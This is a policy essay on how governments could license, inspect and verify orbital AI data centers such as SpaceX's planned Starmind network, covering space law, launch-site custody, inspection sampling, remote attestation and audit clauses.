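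Every six months, SpaceX must report close approaches to other objects, how often its satellites changed course, and how many stopped working or re-entered the atmosphere, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026). The company already files similar reports for Starlink, including one by its vice president David Goldman (2026) for the six months to May 31, 2026. Head Topics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay* adds that SpaceX must avoid interfering with government radio systems and keep to the details it filed with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. These conditions concern debris, traffic and radio, and none of the press accounts mentions a duty to let officials inspect the chips, to protect model weights or to disclose who uses the computers.

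Other companies are planning networks. In late November, Blue Origin was still waiting for the FCC to decide on its application, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). Intel proposed its own design in August, and Starcloud aims to launch a second satellite in 2027.

### How soon orbit could matter

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that data centers in orbit will not provide a meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030. Launch prices alone make this plausible. Head Topics reports that orbital data centers would be financially viable only if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, while SpaceX has recently charged customers who share a rocket more than $6,000 per kilogram.

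Cooling is also difficult. Space is cold, but a vacuum contains no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it:

heat radiated = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here ε measures how well the surface radiates (about 0.9 for a good radiator), σ is a physical constant of 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, A is the area in square meters and T is the temperature in kelvin. New Atlas gives a radiator area of 110 square meters for a Starmind satellite. If both sides radiate at 50 °C, they shed about 122 kilowatts, just enough for the 120 kilowatts of computing. The design therefore looks physically possible, but an operator would need more than 8,000 satellites for one gigawatt of computing. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist, called the million-satellite plan "a fantasy" in KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), partly because launching so much cooling equipment would be expensive.

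SpaceX has a financial reason to be optimistic, since it made AI a central part of its pitch to investors when it went public in June. That may also lead it to spend heavily on making the plan work. The license does not require a single working satellite before late 2033, so SpaceX could miss 2030 without a penalty from the regulator. Governments should not wait that long to write inspection rules, because engineers will settle the design years before launch and nobody can add a monitoring device to a satellite already in orbit.

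### Whether orbit is a legal vacuum

Putting computers in space lets a company avoid planning permission, local water rules and fights with neighbors. But the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which more than 110 countries have joined, still applies in orbit, although some people call orbit a legal vacuum.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits countries from claiming territory in space, so no government can treat a satellite as being on its soil, even if it regularly passes overhead. Article VIII instead leaves jurisdiction and control over a space object with the state that registered it. Under Article VI, states are internationally responsible for what their companies do in space, and the "appropriate" state must authorize and continually supervise private activities.

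Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets members visit each other's stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. This right does not cover a data center orbiting 700 kilometers above the Earth. Article X lets countries ask to observe the flight of objects that others launch, on terms that the two sides have to negotiate. Under Article XI, members must inform the United Nations and the public about their space activities, but only as far as is "feasible and practicable".

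The state of registry thus has authority over the computers, but it still needs domestic laws that apply in orbit. Congress passed one for patents in 1990, which treats an invention used on an American-controlled space object as used in the United States. In October 2026, the FCC took the opposite approach to environmental law. Its new policy treats activities in space as outside the United States, so they need no environmental review, according to РБК-Україна's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*, which cites Ars Technica. For the same reason, an AI law that covered "data centers in the United States" might not apply to Starmind, but a law that covers the developer, like California's, would.

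The United States also lacks an obvious agency to supervise what a satellite computes. The FCC's authority over satellites comes from their use of radio, and SpaceX told the agency that the satellites will normally communicate by laser and use radio only as a backup. The leaders of the House Science Committee already argue that the FCC exceeds its powers when it sets rules on collisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (2026). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, replied that the agency can regulate debris because debris threatens communications satellites. Inspections of AI training would be much harder to justify on that basis.

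The Commerce Department might fill this gap. In December 2025, its Office of Space Commerce asked the industry to comment on a draft system of "mission authorization". If Congress gave it this role, the department could require monitoring equipment as a condition of approval. However, the draft responded to a presidential order meant to make commercial space activity easier and speed up approvals, so the department may be reluctant to add such a requirement.

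### Which governments have power and which have to ask

SpaceX, an American company, will build, launch and operate the Starmind satellites, and the United States will presumably register them. The American government can refuse a launch, order SpaceX to produce records, or require it to stop serving a customer. SpaceX can carry out these orders remotely, so the government can control the satellites without having anyone aboard.

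SpaceX says it will serve "consumers, enterprises, and government users around the world", and each country can regulate sales to its residents and inspect the ground stations on its territory. The EU can also demand documents and model access from a developer that trains in orbit and sells in Europe. But a European regulator that doubted those documents would have to ask the American government or SpaceX to check the satellites.

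China has even less power over Starmind, since SpaceX does little business in China that Beijing could threaten. Beijing can track the satellites, protest and request consultations. The American government is in the same position with Supercomputing-1. No general rule forbids a foreign spacecraft from approaching a satellite and photographing it, but grabbing or opening the satellite would interfere with another state's jurisdiction and might start a serious conflict.

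When a company rents chips on a satellite registered in the United States or China, that country's legal authority can extend to the company even if it has no presence there. A developer in Thailand that trained a model on Starmind, for example, would expose the model's weights to American court orders, and Thai officials would no longer have a building to search.

### The digital flag state

One proposal would make the state that registers a satellite its "digital flag state", responsible for the computing on board as a flag state is responsible for its ships. A foreign regulator would know which government to contact, and that government could not dismiss questions about AI as a private matter between a company and its customers.

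Satellite operators have less choice of registry than shipowners do. Under the 1975 Registration Convention, only a "launching state" can register a space object. This is a state that launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. A company that builds and launches a satellite in Texas cannot simply register it in Liberia. It could try having a subsidiary in a small country buy the launch, but lawyers disagree about whether a private purchase makes that country a launching state.

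Liability is another reason for small countries to be cautious. A launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground, with no limit on the amount, even if nobody was at fault. Few small governments would accept that risk for thousands of satellites in return for registration fees, although a company could offer to insure them.

Satellites can also change owners in orbit. When a Dutch company acquired satellites from the international organization Intelsat, the Netherlands said it was not a launching state but accepted responsibility for them. A digital flag state agreement would need a rule for such transfers. Otherwise, an operator could launch under a strict government and sell to a company under a lax one.

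The existing register would be little use to an AI inspector. A country has to give the United Nations a satellite's basic orbit, the date and place of launch, and its "general function", which could be as vague as "data processing". A useful register would also list the number and type of chips, the company that controls them, and a contact who can answer urgent requests. Governments could also borrow from the American boarding agreement with the Marshall Islands, for example by letting a foreign verifier send challenges directly to the satellites unless the registering state objected within four hours.

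These additions would help most when the operator itself is suspected of cheating. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each government would worry that the other was helping its companies cheat. A digital flag state would leave each government supervising its own satellites, so each would need the right to check the other's satellites before launch.

### From the factory to the launch pad

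The operator's control over a satellite passes through a series of steps, and officials can learn something different at each.

| Stage | Who can check | What they can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | The country where it stands, plus anyone it invites | Which chips, storage and communication links go in | Staff may change something later |
| Payload review | The launching country's regulator | The declared owner, purpose and orbit | Officials mostly read the operator's own description |
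| Launch | The host country and, by agreement, foreign monitors | Whether the inspected satellite is the one that flies | Earlier tampering may be hard to see |
| Ground stations | The country where each station stands | How much data passes through and when | Lasers can send the data to another country |
| Software updates | The operator, and a regulator if the license gives it a role | Whether an update matches the approved version | The approved program may still do forbidden work |
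| Disposal | Anyone with suitable tracking equipment | Whether the satellite has re-entered | The evidence on board burns up |

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and reviews their payloads. It can stop a launch that would endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy interests. Its review concentrates on a payload's hazards, ownership and purpose, and leaves out aspects of a satellite that the FCC already regulates. An operator could accurately describe a satellite as an AI data center without revealing which models it planned to train.

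American launch law gives officials more physical access than the FCC's license seems to. A launch company must let the government place observers at the launch site and wherever workers attach a payload to the rocket. They may monitor the work to check whether the company is complying with its license, or whether the launch poses one of the dangers that would justify stopping it. The FAA has no program for counting AI chips, but it could probably send a chip specialist to a site without a new treaty.

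Export controls are less useful because American rules do not count a launch into space as an export. A company that moves chips from a factory in Texas to a launch pad in Florida does not need an export license for the launch, so the government cannot make inspections a condition of a license. The Chip Security Act would cover chips sent abroad and might not cover chips launched into orbit. The export rules do apply if the company ships the satellite to a foreign launch site or later transfers control of it to a Chinese company.

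The United States has decades of experience guarding satellites at foreign launch sites. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, crashed near the Xichang launch center. Searchers never found the satellite's encryption boards. American investigators later concluded that engineers from the manufacturer, Loral, had improperly helped Chinese experts analyze the crash, and Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002. A 1998 law put satellites under the export rules for missiles and required Defense Department monitors for foreign launches. The companies had to write plans for protecting their technology and pay for the monitoring.

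Monitors attend technical meetings and watch the satellite from its arrival until launch. Newer agreements give them protected space to work in. Under a 2019 agreement with Brazil, the United States controls who may enter certain areas of the Alcântara launch center where companies prepare American equipment. Brazil remains sovereign over the site, but its officials usually need permission to enter those areas.

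The American launch routine is a good precedent for keeping custody of a satellite in another country, but a weaker one for inspecting it. The monitors protect the owner's secrets from the host country, so the owner has reason to welcome them. Someone inspecting AI systems would be trying to learn what the owner has put inside the satellite. Governments would therefore have to combine the launch routine with managed access, for instance by letting inspectors count chips and communication links while covers hide the circuit design.

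Inspectors should examine the satellite shortly before workers load it into the rocket, then seal the computing section and stay nearby. If they inspected it only at the factory, staff could swap a circuit board on the way to the launch pad. SpaceX builds the Starmind satellites, launches them and will connect them through Starlink, so it would write most of the custody records itself. Independent records would therefore be especially valuable for Starmind.

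An operator could also use a launch to hide smuggling. It might buy 10,000 chips, record all of them as sent to orbit, and divert 500 to a secret data center. Nobody could open the satellites in orbit to count the chips, so inspectors would have to read a sample of chip serial numbers before launch and watch the satellites until the rocket left.

### Checking 34 satellites a day

If SpaceX began launching in November 2027 and reached 100,000 satellites by the November 2035 deadline, it would launch an average of 34 a day. A later start would raise that average. Inspectors could not take every satellite apart at that pace, so they would have to choose some at random.

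If 1% of the satellites had been altered, inspectors would probably find one by making 300 random checks over the eight years, or about one every ten days, according to the sampling formula for data centers. But hundreds of other satellites might already be in orbit by then, and inspectors could not go back and examine those as they could the rest of the hardware in a data center.

A better measure is how many altered satellites could get into orbit before inspectors found one. If inspectors examine a share s of all satellites and always recognize the alteration, then

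chance that k altered satellites all escape = (1 − s)ᵏ

If inspectors sampled 5% of satellites, or fewer than two a day, they would have about a 5% chance of missing all of 59 altered ones. At 100 chips each, the 59 would carry 5,900 chips, about twice as many as Moonshot probably used for K3's final training run. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the first 25 altered satellites, which would carry 2,500 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 11% of all satellites, or four a day. If they recognized only half of the alterations they examined, they would need to examine nearly eight a day.

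Inspecting four satellites a day is manageable. If a team of three needed two days for each satellite, eight teams could keep up, with extra staff to cover leave and travel. The teams would have to work where SpaceX prepares its satellites, and the company would need to keep each satellite accessible until the inspectors announced which ones they had chosen. Rockets carry many satellites at once, so inspectors should choose before workers stack them for launch.

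The number of inspections would grow with the network. If a million satellites each lasted five years, SpaceX would have to replace nearly 550 a day to maintain the total. Examining 11% of the replacements would mean about 60 inspections a day. At that scale, inspectors would probably rely on automatic checks of every satellite and use people mainly to investigate anomalies and test whether the automatic checks worked.

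Sampling is much less effective at finding a single special satellite. A sample of 11% of the satellites would have an 89% chance of missing it. Missing it might be tolerable for limits on large training runs, because one satellite with 100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would need about 290 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would be more serious if the satellite held a stolen model ready to use.

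### What changes after launch

Physically inspecting a data center is impractical once it is in orbit. Astronauts serviced the Hubble Space Telescope five times, but engineers had designed Hubble for visits and each one took a space shuttle mission. Robotic spacecraft have since docked with communications satellites to extend their working lives. Opening a sealed rack and reading the numbers on its chips would be far harder, and sending a robot to thousands of satellites would make little sense.

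Putting a data center in orbit also ends the operator's physical access to it, which makes remote attestation more trustworthy. On the ground, an operator with access to a chip may try to extract its private key, attach a probe or replace part of the machine. In orbit, the operator cannot do any of this without sending a spacecraft, which other countries would probably see. The operator also cannot run an undeclared cable out of the data center, so if inspectors count every laser and radio terminal before launch, they know every route by which data can leave.

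Putting a data center in orbit could solve a large problem with network taps, because inspectors could install the taps before launch, seal the computing section and be fairly confident that nobody would rewire it. But no one could repair a tap that failed. The rules would have to state in advance whether the operator must then switch the satellite off, as the draft superintelligence treaty would require for a cluster that nobody can verify.

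The operator may still have tampered with the satellite on the ground. If the operator extracted a chip's private key before inspectors arrived, it could later use another computer to forge that chip's replies perfectly. Inspectors might find no trace of this. They could reduce the risk by following the chips from the manufacturer to the satellite factory, so that the operator never had unsupervised access to them.

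A timing test can reveal some false replies. A verifier with its own ground station could send a challenge by laser to a satellite 700 kilometers overhead. A chip on board can answer in about 4.7 milliseconds, plus the time it takes to sign the message. If the satellite has to pass the challenge to a computer on the ground, the signal makes another 1,400-kilometer round trip, which at least doubles the travel time. A fast reply is therefore evidence that the computer is on the satellite or another one nearby. The verifier would need a direct link to the satellite, which SpaceX has no announced duty to provide.

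Governments can also watch a satellite from outside. Radar and telescopes can follow an object 70 meters across, so an operator could not secretly move it or pretend that it had re-entered. According to an FCC summary, the draft of the licensing reform that the agency adopted in July 2026 would have required operators to share tracking data. Tracking does not show what the satellite computes, but it does give governments a record of its location, which they would not have for a data center hidden in a foreign city.

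A verifier could learn a little more from a satellite's heat, because the satellite has to radiate away nearly all the electricity its chips use. The American Astronomical Society has warned that this heat could disturb infrared observations, so sensitive telescopes may be able to measure it. By the earlier formula, a radiator sheds about 122 kilowatts at 50 °C but only about 62 at 0 °C. If the operator reports that every chip on a satellite has failed but the radiator stays hot, the verifier has good reason to doubt the report.

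Verifiers need some check of this kind because broken chips will accumulate. At the American supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a network of 100,000 satellites with 100 chips each would lose about 45,000 chips annually, and radiation might raise that number. On the ground, a technician can remove a chip that has stopped responding and show it to an inspector, but in orbit the operator can only say that it is broken. Chips reported as broken would be hard to combine into a secret training run if they were scattered one or two to a satellite. Officials should be much more suspicious if whole groups of neighboring satellites stopped responding.

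Software is the larger remaining problem. Operators need to update satellites to fix faults and security holes, but they can use the same update system to switch a satellite from answering customers' questions to training a model, without changing the firmware that attestation checks. Regulators could require chips to run only programs signed by both the operator and a verifier. This would prevent unapproved changes, but it could delay urgent repairs, and a foreign government that held the verifier's key could block the operator's work.

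A less strict rule would require the operator to give an outside party the hash of every update before sending the update to the satellite. Satellite companies commonly keep a working copy of a satellite's equipment on the ground for testing, and inspectors could run the update there to see what it does. Inspectors would still have to use attestation to confirm that the satellite had loaded the same version.

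All of these checks depend on what officials did before launch. If a satellite launched with inspected hardware, fixed connections and sealed taps, it might be easier to verify than a data center in a country that refuses visits. Otherwise, a verifier would know only the satellite's position and perhaps its temperature, and would have to rely on the operator's claims for everything else.

### Audit clauses for a computer nobody can visit

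Customers face the same problem in their contracts. A lawyer at the American firm Jones Walker says audit rights that assume physical access are effectively unenforceable for orbital data centers. A company may promise to let an auditor into the facility, but no court can make the visit possible after launch. At most, the customer can seek compensation or end the contract.

European banks would have particular difficulty using Starmind. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires their contracts for important functions to grant inspection rights and to name the regions or countries where the provider processes data. If a contract named orbit as the region, the supervisor would still know little about whose law applies. The bank could add the satellite's state of registry and the ground stations, but supervisors would have to decide whether that was enough. They might also accept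 another form of assurance in place of inspecting the satellite.

The lawyer's criticism is strongest against standard clauses that companies copy from contracts for buildings. A clause written for satellites could give the customer's auditor the right to:

- examine the hardware and record chip identifiers before launch;
- send attestation challenges at any time and receive the signed replies;
- visit the ground stations and control center;
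- obtain the hash of each software update before it goes up;
- copy the satellite's logs before the operator disposes of it.

A court could enforce most of these rights because they concern places, people and files on the ground. Customers who sign up after launch are in a weaker position because they missed the only chance to inspect. They would need an earlier auditor's records and would have to trust that the auditor looked for the right things. Launch inspections by a public authority could serve every later customer, much as a building inspector's certificate serves later tenants.

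The last right on the list matters because satellites usually burn up at the end of their lives. Trackers can confirm a re-entry, which is better evidence of destruction than a recycler's certificate, but investigators lose the chips and any logs stored on board. An operator under investigation could destroy evidence this way and call it routine disposal. Regulators could require the operator to transmit the logs first, and a preservation order could forbid it to lower the satellite's orbit until it had done so, unless waiting risked a collision. If the FCC eventually lets SpaceX send old satellites into orbit around the Sun, their chips would survive, but investigators would have no practical way to retrieve them.
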